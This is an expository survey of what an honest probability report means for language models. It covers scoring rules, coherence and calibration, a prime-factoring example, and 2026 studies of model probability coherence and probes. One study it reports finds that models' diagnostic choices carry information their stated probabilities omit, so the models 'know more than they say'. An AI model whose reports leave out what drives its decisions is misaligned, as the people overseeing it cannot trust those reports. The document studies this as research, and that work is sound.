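# What a truthful report means for a computationally bounded model without coherent beliefs

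## Reports, beliefs and bounded computation

A probability forecast assigns a claim a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow or 0.02 for a default on a loan. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have a well-developed account of what makes such a forecast honest. The forecaster holds a degree of belief and reports it, and payment by a suitable formula gives the forecaster a reason to do so. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, now output probabilities too, but the account fits them less well. It assumes that a definite belief exists before anyone asks for it, and that beliefs about logically related claims are consistent with one another. A network may have no definite belief before it is asked, and no system with limited computing time can make all its beliefs consistent in this way. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for a model's reported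 probability to be truthful.

### The same-digit question

Someone draws two large prime numbers at random, multiplies them, and hands over only the product, N. Do the two primes end in the same digit?

N settles the answer completely. A reasoner with unlimited time factors N, looks at the two last digits and answers 1 or 0. A reasoner with limited time cannot factor N but can still read N's own last digit, and that turns out to be worth something. Every large prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and among large random primes the four endings are, to a very good approximation, equally common. So there are sixteen equally likely pairs of endings, and they give N the following last digits (bold where the two primes match):

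| | second prime ends in 1 | in 3 | in 7 | in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **first prime ends in 1** | **1** | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| **in 3** | 3 | **9** | 1 | 7 |
| **in 7** | 7 | 1 | **9** | 3 |
| **in 9** | 9 | 7 | 3 | **1** |

An N that ends in 3 or 7 never comes from a matching pair, so the chance of a match is 0. An N that ends in 1 comes from (1,1), (9,9), (3,7) or (7,3), and two of those four match, so the chance is 1/2. The chance is also 1/2 for an N that ends in 9. A reasoner who ignores even the last digit would assign a chance of 4/16, or 1/4.

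When N ends in 1, the question of whether a limited reasoner could beat 1/2 becomes a better-studied one, whether it can tell if 5 is a square modulo N. A number is a *square modulo N* if it is the remainder that some perfect square leaves on division by N. By the law of quadratic reciprocity, 5 is a square modulo a large prime exactly when that prime ends in 1 or 9. If N's two primes both end in 1, or both in 9, then 5 is a square modulo each of them, and so modulo N. If one ends in 3 and the other in 7, 5 is a square modulo neither. So for N ending in 1, the two primes end in the same digit exactly when 5 is a square modulo N. For N ending in 9, they do so exactly when it is not. For example, 341 is 11 × 31, and 37² = 1369 leaves remainder 5 on division by 341, while 221 is 13 × 17, and no square leaves remainder 5 on division by 221.

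This is quick to decide if the primes are known, but nobody has published an efficient method that works without them. The usual shortcut is to compute the Jacobi symbol, which doesn't require factoring N, but the symbol is +1 in both cases and so can't distinguish them. Cryptographers have based encryption schemes on the difficulty of this kind of problem since the early 1980s.

### Whether the problem is still hard

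Nobody has proved that this problem is hard, and the same is true of essentially every useful problem in cryptography. We therefore have to assume that, for N of 2,048 bits (617 decimal digits) or more, no feasible computation on non-quantum hardware does noticeably better than 1/2 when N ends in 1 or 9. Cryptographers usually make a closely related assumption, about a randomly drawn number rather than 5, and a fast way of factoring would make both assumptions false.

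Assumptions of this type have come into question in 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography now in use. The companies named no algorithm, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. The little that is public about factoring is mildly reassuring. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed sources, that the findings did not break RSA-2048, the encryption standard whose public keys contain a 2,048-bit product of two primes. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, describe guidance from the US National Security Agency that still suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. The agency would be unlikely to suggest this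 if it thought that factoring such large numbers had become practical.

Published work has mostly made progress on smaller numbers. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit challenge number in September, using Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing software. This took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys but none that threaten 2,048-bit keys. The biggest theoretical step is a computer-checked proof by Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*. The best earlier bound for a method that uses no randomness was about $N^{1/5}$ steps, and Rousseau's proof replaces the $1/5$ with an exponent that shrinks towards zero as N grows. For an n-bit number, the running time stays below $C_k 2^{n/k}$ for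 every k, for some constant $C_k$. This grows more slowly than any exponential, but Rousseau does not show that it is polynomial, and a bound of this form does not guarantee anything about numbers of practical size.

As far as anyone outside a few laboratories can tell, the assumption still holds, though it is in more doubt than it was a year ago. If it proved false, the example would need a different hard problem.

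### Credence, coherence and calibration

A *report* is the probability that a system states, or outputs numerically, for a question. A *credence* is the degree of belief, also between 0 and 1, that an agent supposedly holds before it reports anything. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, the philosopher James Joyce describes it as a level of confidence, roughly how disposed a person is to presuppose the claim in reasoning. Unlike a report, a credence can't be read directly and has to be inferred.

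A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the probability axioms: no probability is below 0, certainties get 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive claims is true equals the sum of their probabilities. An equivalent definition uses bets. A system that gives a claim a probability of 0.6 is treated as willing to buy or sell, at a price of 0.60, a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. If N ends in 1 and the system gives 0.6 to "the primes match" and 0.6 to "the primes differ", a bettor can sell it both tickets for a total of 1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, whatever the factors are, so the system loses 0.20. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*, and a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when it allows no Dutch book.

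In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per ticket traded, which is 0.10 here. The paper restates a known result that this profit equals the distance to coherence. In this example, the smallest adjustment that makes the prices coherent moves each of them by 0.10, to 0.5 and 0.5.

A system is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives probability v, a fraction v turn out positive. This is a weaker requirement than it sounds. On the same-digit question, three reasoners are all calibrated: one who factors N, one who reads its last digit and reports 1/2 or 0, and one who never looks at N and always reports 1/4. Only checking the record separately for each last digit reveals the third reasoner's failure. This is the idea behind multicalibration, which requires calibration within every one of a chosen collection of groups,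 which may overlap.

### Honesty, and rules that pay for it

*Truthfulness* is saying what is true, and *honesty* is saying what one believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes the two and defines an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs. A reasoner who has got no further than the last digit but confidently answers yes will be right half the time, and is then truthful but not honest. A reasoner who makes an arithmetic mistake and sincerely reports the wrong answer is still honest, even though the report is false.

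That is clear enough for plain assertions, but probabilities are more awkward. The primes either match or they don't, so no fact about N makes a report of 1/2 true. The traditional response is to set truth aside and reward honesty instead.

The payment works because whoever drew the primes knows the answer and can charge a penalty that depends on the report and the outcome. Such a formula is a *scoring rule*. It is *proper* if the expected penalty, computed with any probability p, is lowest when the report is p, and *strictly proper* if only p achieves the minimum. The best-known example is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950. The penalty is the squared difference between the report r and the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. For an agent with credence p the expected penalty is

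$$
\begin{aligned}
E(r) &= p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 \\
&= r^2 - 2pr + p \\
&= (r-p)^2 + p(1-p).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only at r = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Other plausible-looking penalties can reward misreporting. If the penalty is the distance between the report r and the outcome, its expected value for someone with credence p is p + r(1 − 2p). This is linear in r, so anyone with a credence above 1/2 does best to report 1. Joyce gives the example of a fair die. A person has credence 5/6 in each of the six claims "face j will not come up". Under the distance penalty, that person expects a lower penalty from being certain of all six claims, although one face must come up.

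The Brier score also separates the three calibrated reasoners. The one who factors N gets a penalty of 0. The one who reads the last digit gets a penalty of 1/4 on half the cases and 0 on the rest, an average of 1/8. The one who always says 1/4 gets an average penalty of 3/16.

### What coherence asks of a limited reasoner

Part of coherence is assigning equal probabilities to logically equivalent claims. Joyce states this in a footnote, as an assumption of the framework. For N ending in 1, "the primes match" and "5 is a square modulo N" are equivalent, so a system that assigns them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 is open to a Dutch book even if it has not learned quadratic reciprocity.

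For any particular N, arithmetic implies either that the primes match or that they differ. A coherent agent must give credence 1 to whatever follows from the axioms, a demand philosophers call *logical omniscience*. The only coherent credence that the primes match is therefore 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, and 1/2 is incoherent even though it seems sensible. A bookie can make a Dutch book against an agent with credence 1/2 using a single bet, by buying the ticket from the agent at 0.50 if the primes match or selling it at that price if they differ. The correct side of the bet wins in every logically possible case, but nobody can tell which side that is without solving the problem.

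Treating "the primes match" as an unanalysed claim that could be true or false makes 1/2 coherent again, but only relative to a chosen list of logical connections. Even with a finite list, a full check is generally infeasible. With n yes-or-no claims, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, and a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the combinations that logic allows. Dragonevskiy cites the standard result that deciding this is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. Checking groups of a fixed size, such as all pairs or all triples, takes only polynomial time.

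Small checks miss some inconsistencies. Suppose we toss three coins and give 0.9 to each of the claims "the first and second differ", "the second and third differ" and "the first and third differ". Every pair of prices passes, because any two of these claims can be true together. But a coin has only two sides, so all three claims can't be true, and a buyer of all three tickets pays 2.70 and collects at most 2.

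Full coherence checks are still infeasible, despite OpenAI's announcement in October 2026 that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that implies exponential running times for many problems of this kind. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer's memory could hold a larger input.

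Joyce gives a reason to want coherence that doesn't depend on imaginary bettors. If we score credences for accuracy, with the Brier score for instance, then for any incoherent set there is a coherent set that is strictly more accurate in every possible world. The pair (0.6, 0.6) from the Dutch book has an average penalty of 0.26 whether the primes match or differ, while (0.5, 0.5) has 0.25 either way. Geometrically, the coherent sets form a convex region with the possible worlds at its corners, and moving from a point outside the region to the nearest point in it reduces the distance to every corner. No rival can beat coherent credences in every world, because it would then also do better in expectation by the coherent agent's own probabilities, which strict propriety rules out.

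This is a strong argument for an agent who can tell which worlds are possible. For the same-digit question, only one world is possible, and the coherent credence that scores better than 1/2 in that world is the correct answer. The theorem guarantees that a better credence exists but doesn't help a limited reasoner find it. If such a reasoner wants coherence anyway, it can guess 0 or 1. The guess will be coherent half the time, but its average Brier penalty is 1/2, compared with 1/4 for reporting 1/2, so the incoherent report is better for this reasoner.

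### When there is no credence to report

The instruction "report what you believe" can still have meaning when beliefs are incoherent. A person with a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation could state both numbers. The Brier score would no longer give them a reason to, because weighting the penalties for yes and no by 0.6 each makes 0.5 the report with the lowest total penalty. The problem is more serious when there is no single credence for a claim. The proof above needs a value for p, and without one there is no expected penalty to minimise.

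A language model could easily be in that position. Dragonevskiy gives the example of a model that learns to predict text by two authors with recognisably different styles, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. A perfect predictor of that text gives the claim a high probability when the question is written in the first author's style and a low one when it is written in the second's. Both probabilities are correct as predictions of text, and there is no more reason to call one the model's belief about the claim than the other. Researchers can test whether real models behave like this by checking whether their probabilities are consistent with one another.

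Friedl and colleagues acknowledge the worry that AI systems "may not have interpretable beliefs". Their formal treatment represents beliefs as a causal model of the world and assumes that every agent makes optimal use of its model. They mention that one agent might out-reason another because it has more computing power, but they set aside this possibility, on which the same-digit question depends. They are mainly concerned with *latent questions*, whose answers the people training or checking the system cannot observe. Those people cannot base a penalty on the right answer, so they have to rely more on the system's honesty in the cases where it is least clear what honesty means.

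One possible solution is to find a belief after all. We might find it in the network's internal activity, or infer it from the network's choices, following the tradition of inferring a person's credences from the bets they would accept. If something in the system plays the role of p consistently enough across wordings and tasks, then an honest report is one that matches it.

The alternative is to ignore what lies behind the report, treat the system as a *predictor*, a function from cases to probabilities, and judge its truthfulness by which tests its outputs pass. Multicalibration is one family of tests. Another is outcome indistinguishability, which requires that no observer with limited computing power can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the stated probabilities. The constant report of 1/4 fails because the primes' last digits never match when N ends in 3, which an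 observer can detect by looking at the last digit of N. The reasoner who says 1/2 or 0 passes that test and, if the hardness assumption holds, any other test that an observer without the factors has the computing power to run.

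## Tests of whether a model's probabilities fit together

A researcher can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.80 that a pump will fail within 30 days, then gives 0.35 in a fresh conversation when asked for the probability that it will not fail in that time. At least one of these numbers is wrong, whatever happens to the pump. The second question needs a fresh conversation because a model with its first answer in context can subtract it from 1. The check also works on latent questions and on forecasts that won't resolve for years.

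Such experiments test much less than full coherence, because they use only logical relations that are plain from the wording of the questions. A model doesn't have to notice, for example, that the same-digit question is equivalent to one about squares modulo N. Limited computing power is therefore a weaker excuse for failing these tests.

In an early test, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that language models' probability judgments violate basic probability identities, in patterns similar to those of people. Paleka and colleagues then scored forecasting models by how much a bettor could win by exploiting their inconsistencies. Feng (2026) notes in *JevBench* that these scores correlated with the models' later Brier scores. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites Paleka and colleagues, along with an earlier study by Fluri and colleagues, for the finding that larger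 models break some logical and probabilistic rules less often.

### A test of the law of total probability

The most informative test of recent models comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*. It uses the law of total probability. Suppose that some other fact bears on X and could be in any of several states z. The probability of X is then the average of its probabilities in those states, weighted by how likely each state is:

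$$P(X)=\sum_z P(X\mid z)\,P(z).$$

The model has to infer this other fact from records, because the prompt never states it.

One item concerns whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Of all sources, 65% are careful and report correctly 85% of the time, while the rest are careless and report correctly 55% of the time. A source with no track record reports that the plant will stay open. So does the Vigoum Gazette, which was right in one of three past reports. A third source, which was right in all five of its past reports, says the plant will close. The unstated fact is whether the Gazette is careful.

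By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so

$$P(\text{close}) = 0.258\times 0.114 + 0.742\times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

Potash puts five questions to the model in separate conversations: the probability of closure, the probability of each kind of Gazette, and the probability of closure given each kind. Imagine a model that gets the last four right but answers 0.40 to the first. Its own pieces imply 0.307, and the *residual* is the gap between the two numbers in log-odds:

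$$r=\ln\frac{0.40}{0.60}-\ln\frac{0.307}{0.693}\approx 0.41.$$

Log-odds give more weight to differences between probabilities near 0 and 1, so doubling a probability from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from a third to a half. A residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near one half.

Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Some items state every probability, as this one does, and others use only words like "usually". Many items adapt claims from HoVer, a fact-checking dataset, with invented names so models can't answer from memory. Every item has an exact true answer, so error can be measured separately from incoherence. All the figures below are in log-odds, and the next subsection explains the two middle columns.

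| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Mean error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.73 |
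| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.50 |

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differs from the probability implied by the model's own decomposition by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. This is evidence against the premise that models have no coherent probabilities, at least for these two models and this kind of question. The weaker models fail mainly when they must supply their own numbers or follow several linked claims. On synthetic items that state every probability, no model's mean residual exceeds 0.055. On the HoVer items with only verbal descriptions, the mean residual reaches 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini, compared with 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

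More reasoning doesn't seem to make a model's answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. These models differ in many other ways, but Potash also compared different wordings of the same question within each model and found that answers were no more coherent for the wordings that led to more reasoning.

### Noise and persistent incoherence

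A residual of 0.3 may arise because the model's answers shift with the phrasing and happen to disagree this time. Averaging over several phrasings then removes the gap, and the model could still have a single coherent set of credences that was measured noisily. If the gap stays near 0.3 however the question is phrased, noisy measurement of coherent credences can't explain it.

To separate the two, Potash asked 60 items in three wordings ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that"). The residual for item i in wording k is modelled as

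$$r_{ik}=\mu_i+e_{ik},$$

where $\mu_i$ is a fixed gap and $e_{ik}$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The variation among an item's three residuals gives an estimate of $\sigma^2$. Their average $\bar r_i$ still contains a third of the noise variance, so the estimate of the persistent part subtracts it:

$$\text{persistent residual}=\sqrt{\max\left(0,\ \tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i \bar r_i^2-\sigma^2/3\right)}.$$

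If every item had residuals of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2, the estimate would be 0. If every item had residuals of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, the estimate would be about 0.30, even though these residuals are typically smaller in absolute value than those in the first case.

GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero while Gemini's persist. DeepSeek has a median residual of 0.013 and is nearly exact on most items, but it is consistently wrong on a few. The persistent gaps differ in direction from item to item, so a constant correction wouldn't remove them.

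These estimates are rough because they rest on 83 comparisons from 57 items, and the intervals for GLM and Gemini overlap a good deal. The three wordings differ only in their opening words, so a gap that persists across them might still disappear under a more thorough rephrasing.

Sometimes the cause of an inconsistency can be identified. In a related test about causes, one item concerns 300 batteries from two production lines. The question is how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek correctly gave the share from the older line (0.54) and the rates for slow-charged batteries from each line (0.791 for the older, 0.386 for the newer). Together these imply 0.605. When asked directly, DeepSeek instead gave the rate among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly, 0.6735, which is higher because most of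 those batteries came from the older line.

### Negations and exhaustive lists

Simpler checks also reveal systematic errors. TypeSafe's model Jev answers yes/no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Jev 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For instance, a premise may entail a hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open. For each label, they asked Jev whether it applies and, in a separate request, whether it does not.

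The sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Random variation between identical requests would account for only about 0.013 of this difference. On the same questions, the sum for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model run with its reasoning mode off, differed from 1 by 0.122 when the model wrote out its probabilities and by 0.293 when Li and colleagues read them from its first output token.

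Jev did worse on the full list of labels. The probabilities it gave to the three labels in separate questions summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Since exactly one label applies, a coherent model's three probabilities must average 1/3, but Jev's averaged 0.380, which is 0.047 too high. This excess is counted once in a negation pair and three times in the list of labels, so a single bias can make a model look good on negation pairs and noticeably worse on the full list. Sensitivity to wording may also explain some of the error, since Jev's answers to "not X" and to "either Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, differed by 0.060 on average.

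In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) measured the direction of such errors by asking 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure in 60 scenarios, such as a student taking an exam. Their score is the stated probability of success minus the one implied by the stated probability of failure, in percentage points. Fourteen models had positive scores, up to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had −5.1 and −7.7. When the scenario stated the base rate, every model repeated it and scored 0.

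The score is the sum of the model's answers for success and failure minus 100, so a positive score shows that the two answers together are too high, as Jev's are for single labels. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimism, but that reading is doubtful, because a model that consistently raised success by 10 points and lowered failure by 10 would be plainly optimistic and would score 0. A general tendency to give high numbers would also produce a positive score. GPT-5.4-mini's answers fit this description, since they average above 50 for both success and failure.

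### Written answers, token probabilities and probes

Li and colleagues' two results for Qwen came from the same network and the same questions but showed opposite errors. Qwen's first-token probabilities implied an answer of no to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Its written probabilities implied yes to both in 47 pairs and no to both in only 10. Much of the measured incoherence therefore depends on how one reads a probability from the network.

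A written probability is text the model produces when asked for a number, and it follows the patterns of such text. For example, 70% of Qwen's answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. A token probability is the network's prediction of the next word, so it also depends on the answer format and on how often "no" follows questions of that form. Sampling many answers and counting how often they agree measures how stable the output is. It gives a credence only if the model varies its answers in proportion to its uncertainty.

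Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, show how much the choice of confidence measure can matter. They gave a Qwen reasoning model questions that take two steps to answer, and then the second step alone with the first answer supplied. Anyone who gets the whole question right also gets the second step right, so confidence in the whole question should never be higher than confidence in the second step. The model's written confidence broke this rule on 4.9% of questions, and agreement among 16 sampled answers broke it on 31%.

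The written answers did better only because nearly all of them were close to 1, which left little room for two of them to be in the wrong order. For the same reason, they did very badly on another check. Confidence over all the different answers to a question should sum to 1, but the total was too high by about 5 on average. The 31% is also an imperfect measure of incoherent belief because, as Matta and colleagues point out, the sampling frequencies may not reflect the model's credences. The frequencies are noisy too. With 16 samples, a frequency near one half has a standard error of 0.125, so even a coherent model would sometimes appear to break the rule.

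A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a network's internal activations instead of its output. Researchers usually train it on labelled examples. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had an average calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's written probabilities. Forecasts with a written probability of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. This shows that the activations contain better information than the written probabilities. However, the probe may have learned its calibration from the training labels, so the result doesn't establish that the activations contain a calibrated credence.

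*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests why the methods disagree. In Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer predicted both the model's verbal confidence and a separate, calibrated measure of confidence, each largely independently of the other. The paper concludes that both are "lossy readouts of a richer internal representation". If so, different methods extract different numbers from the same state, and it's unclear which number an honest report should match. Choosing the most accurate method doesn't settle this, because *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the ranking of written and token confidence can change with how they are compared.

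Probes have not found a coherent set of beliefs inside models, at least older ones. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on 12 open models released between February 2024 and March 2025. The probes gave each statement P a probability of being true, false or neither, and did the same for conditionals of the form "Given x, P". Coherence requires these probabilities to satisfy four inequalities. One is that the conditional can't be more likely to be true than P, because in the paper's logic the conditional is true only in cases where P is true.

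At most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four, but the typical violation was modest. The median root-mean-square change needed to make a pair's nine probabilities coherent was 0.015 per probability for statements about city locations and 0.062 for word definitions. A change of 0.062 is larger than it may seem, since it is about the same size as moving 0.13 from "true" to "false" for one statement and leaving the other probabilities unchanged. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences between the probes, because those for statements and for conditionals had different training labels.

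Dies and colleagues call a belief stable if its probability stays above a threshold when the model considers it alongside other claims that it doesn't reject. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more on average when a user challenged them than more stable beliefs with similar probabilities did, but the effect was clearly positive in only 11.

### One conversation or several

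Most of these experiments ask each question in a separate conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested both separate and shared conversations with 30 scenarios about future events, using rewordings, complements and nested events. In separate conversations, more than half the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B had a violation in only one scenario. A discrepancy of 0.01 counts the same as one of 0.5 in these rates, so they can't be compared with the average misses above.

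The models can evidently apply the rules of probability to numbers already in their context. But this is weak evidence that a model has a credence before anyone asks for it. A model that gives a claim a probability of 0.7 more or less arbitrarily can still give its negation 0.3, and in the next conversation it can give 0.6 and 0.4.

The same study shows that a model's probabilities can depend heavily on the computation it does after being asked. Filbry and colleagues gave models a set of fictional proteins, the probability distributions of their properties and some experimental results, and asked which protein was under study. For a hypothesis whose correct probability was 0.967, Gemma gave 0.643 with reasoning off and 0.967 with reasoning on. In a harder version, where the correct probabilities have no simple formula, Gemini wrote as if it had run a simulation, which it had no means of doing.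 It gave 0.847 to a hypothesis whose correct probability was 0.261. With access to a code interpreter, it ran the simulation and gave 0.266. It would be odd to say that the interpreter revealed a credence Gemini already had.

### Why models pass easy checks and fail harder ones

In Potash's experiment, each model's probabilities for the possible states of the unstated fact summed to almost exactly 1. The median difference from 1 was at most 0.02 for every model, including those with large residuals.

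A model can calculate how likely the plant is to stay open by repeating its calculation for closure and subtracting the result from 1. The two answers then add up to 1 even if the calculation is wrong, so 0.2 and 0.8 pass even though the correct answers are 0.307 and 0.693. The law of total probability compares the results of several different calculations, whose errors don't necessarily cancel.

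Tests that check only an inequality are even easier to pass. If two independent events have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, both occur with probability 0.42, but a model can answer anything up to 0.6 without breaking the rule that a conjunction is no more probable than either part. The five models that Cho and Koshiyama tested broke this rule on 0–10% of items. The same models failed 27–47% of the time on a test with a ladder of increasingly strong evidence, where the probability should move steadily in one direction. Part of that difference may arise because each ladder gives a model several chances to fail. If each of three steps has a 10% chance of going the wrong way, 27% of ladders contain at least one reversal. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, similarly find that the guaranteed profit from betting against models grows when the events have richer logical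 relations.

But when Feng tested 21 small, openly released models that return probabilities directly, negation was their weakest area. One template asks whether it is false that the answer to a question is yes. With that template, the probabilities for the original and negated questions came within 0.05 of summing to 1 in only 7% of cases.

### Coherent but wrong

A model that overlooked the Gazette's track record would put the probability that the Gazette is careful at 0.67 instead of 0.258, and the probability that the textile plant closes at 0.67 × 0.114 + 0.33 × 0.374, or 0.20. Its answers would fit together perfectly, with a residual of 0, but its error would be 0.57 in log-odds, larger than the error of the imaginary model with the residual of 0.41. Similarly, a reasoner who always answers 1/4 to the same-digit question and 3/4 to its negation passes every negation check.

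In Feng's benchmark, a reference model that ignores its input and spreads probability evenly over the available answers scores 89.4 out of 100 for coherence. The best of the 21 real models scores 83.9. The reference model loses points only on checks such as merging two of four options, where it gives the merged option 1/3 instead of 1/2.

A large residual is still a useful warning of error. Within every model Potash tested, larger residuals went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this correlation is guaranteed, because a direct answer and a decomposition that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Where the gap was large, the direct answer was usually the worse of the two for Gemini, and the decomposition usually was for Haiku. A small residual doesn't guarantee a small error. On items with residuals of at most 0.1, the models' average errors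 were still between 0.21 and 0.41, although on items with only verbal descriptions, some of this error reflects how a model turns a word like "usually" into a number.

Adjusting answers until they agree doesn't necessarily improve them either. Dragonevskiy found that forcing a model's probabilities for paraphrases to match lowered its accuracy on those items from 50.0% to 46.8%. Larger models also seemed more coherent partly because they gave more extreme answers regardless of the question. Coherence also doesn't show that a model acts on the probabilities it reports. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) treats that as a separate property with its own tests.

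## Tests of whether stated probabilities explain a model's choices

A model's choices may indicate a definite credence, much as a person's bets do, even when its stated probabilities are slightly off. That credence could serve as the p in a scoring rule.

### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Philosophers call a version of this idea *interpretationism*, on which a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict its actions, assuming it acts rationally. Its best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates Dennett's view with Heddy, who boards up windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions. The belief that a hurricane may be coming explains all these actions, while a physicist's description of Heddy's movements would miss what they have in common. For Dennett, to have a belief is to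 fit a pattern like this, so a sophisticated enough chess program has beliefs too.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that beliefs, desires and intentions also give the easiest explanation of some of what language models write. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers the opposite possibility, that the models' behaviour is "too disorganized and happenstance" for them to count as having beliefs. Researchers can measure how organised the behaviour is.

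### When a decision reveals more than the report

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Khurram Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's stated probabilities explain its diagnostic choices. They gave the model a short description of a patient and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the model could make a diagnosis and which diagnosis it would choose if it had to. They classified the answers as diagnosing the condition, ruling it out, or deferring.

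Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of having a condition, then diagnoses it in 40 and rules it out in 60. If 0.30 reflects all the information the model uses, these decisions differ only by chance, and the condition should be equally common in both groups. But suppose 24 of the 40 have it and only 6 of the 60. The reports are perfectly calibrated, because 30 of the 100 patients are ill, yet the decisions separate patients with a 60% risk from patients with a 10% risk. Such agents must, in the paper's phrase, "know more than they say", because some difference between the patients affects their decisions and is missing from their reports.

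This argument doesn't require any knowledge of what the model wants. Let x be the patient's description, θ the patient's true condition and u(a, θ) the value to the agent of action a in that condition. The paper considers any agent whose probabilities of choosing each action, q(x), solve

$$
q(x)\in\arg\max_{\lambda}\Big\{\sum_a \lambda_a\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x)\,u(a,\theta)-C(\lambda)\Big\}.
$$

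Here λ ranges over possible sets of choice probabilities, and C is a penalty that allows for randomness or a habit of sticking to a default. The patient's description affects the choice only through the credence P(θ | x), so two patients assigned the same credence get the same choice probabilities, whatever u and C are. Once we know the credence, the decision gives no further information about who is ill. The same holds for agents with unusual attitudes to risk.

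The argument assumes that u doesn't depend on the patient. A model that preferred to diagnose older people would fail the test, because age predicts disease. Yamin and colleagues accept this, since no observation could distinguish such a preference from a belief about older people's risk. Without the restriction, any behaviour would fit some set of preferences.

They tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with 200 patients per setting and five repetitions. The heart disease cases came from hospital records and the diabetes cases from a US health survey. The fever and colic cases came from a specialist's probability models of childhood illness. The table shows the reduction in squared error when a statistical prediction of who was ill used the model's decision as well as its report. In the imaginary example, the error would fall from 0.21 to 0.15, a reduction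 of 29%.

| Reduction in error (%) | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 | 16.3 |
| Colic | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
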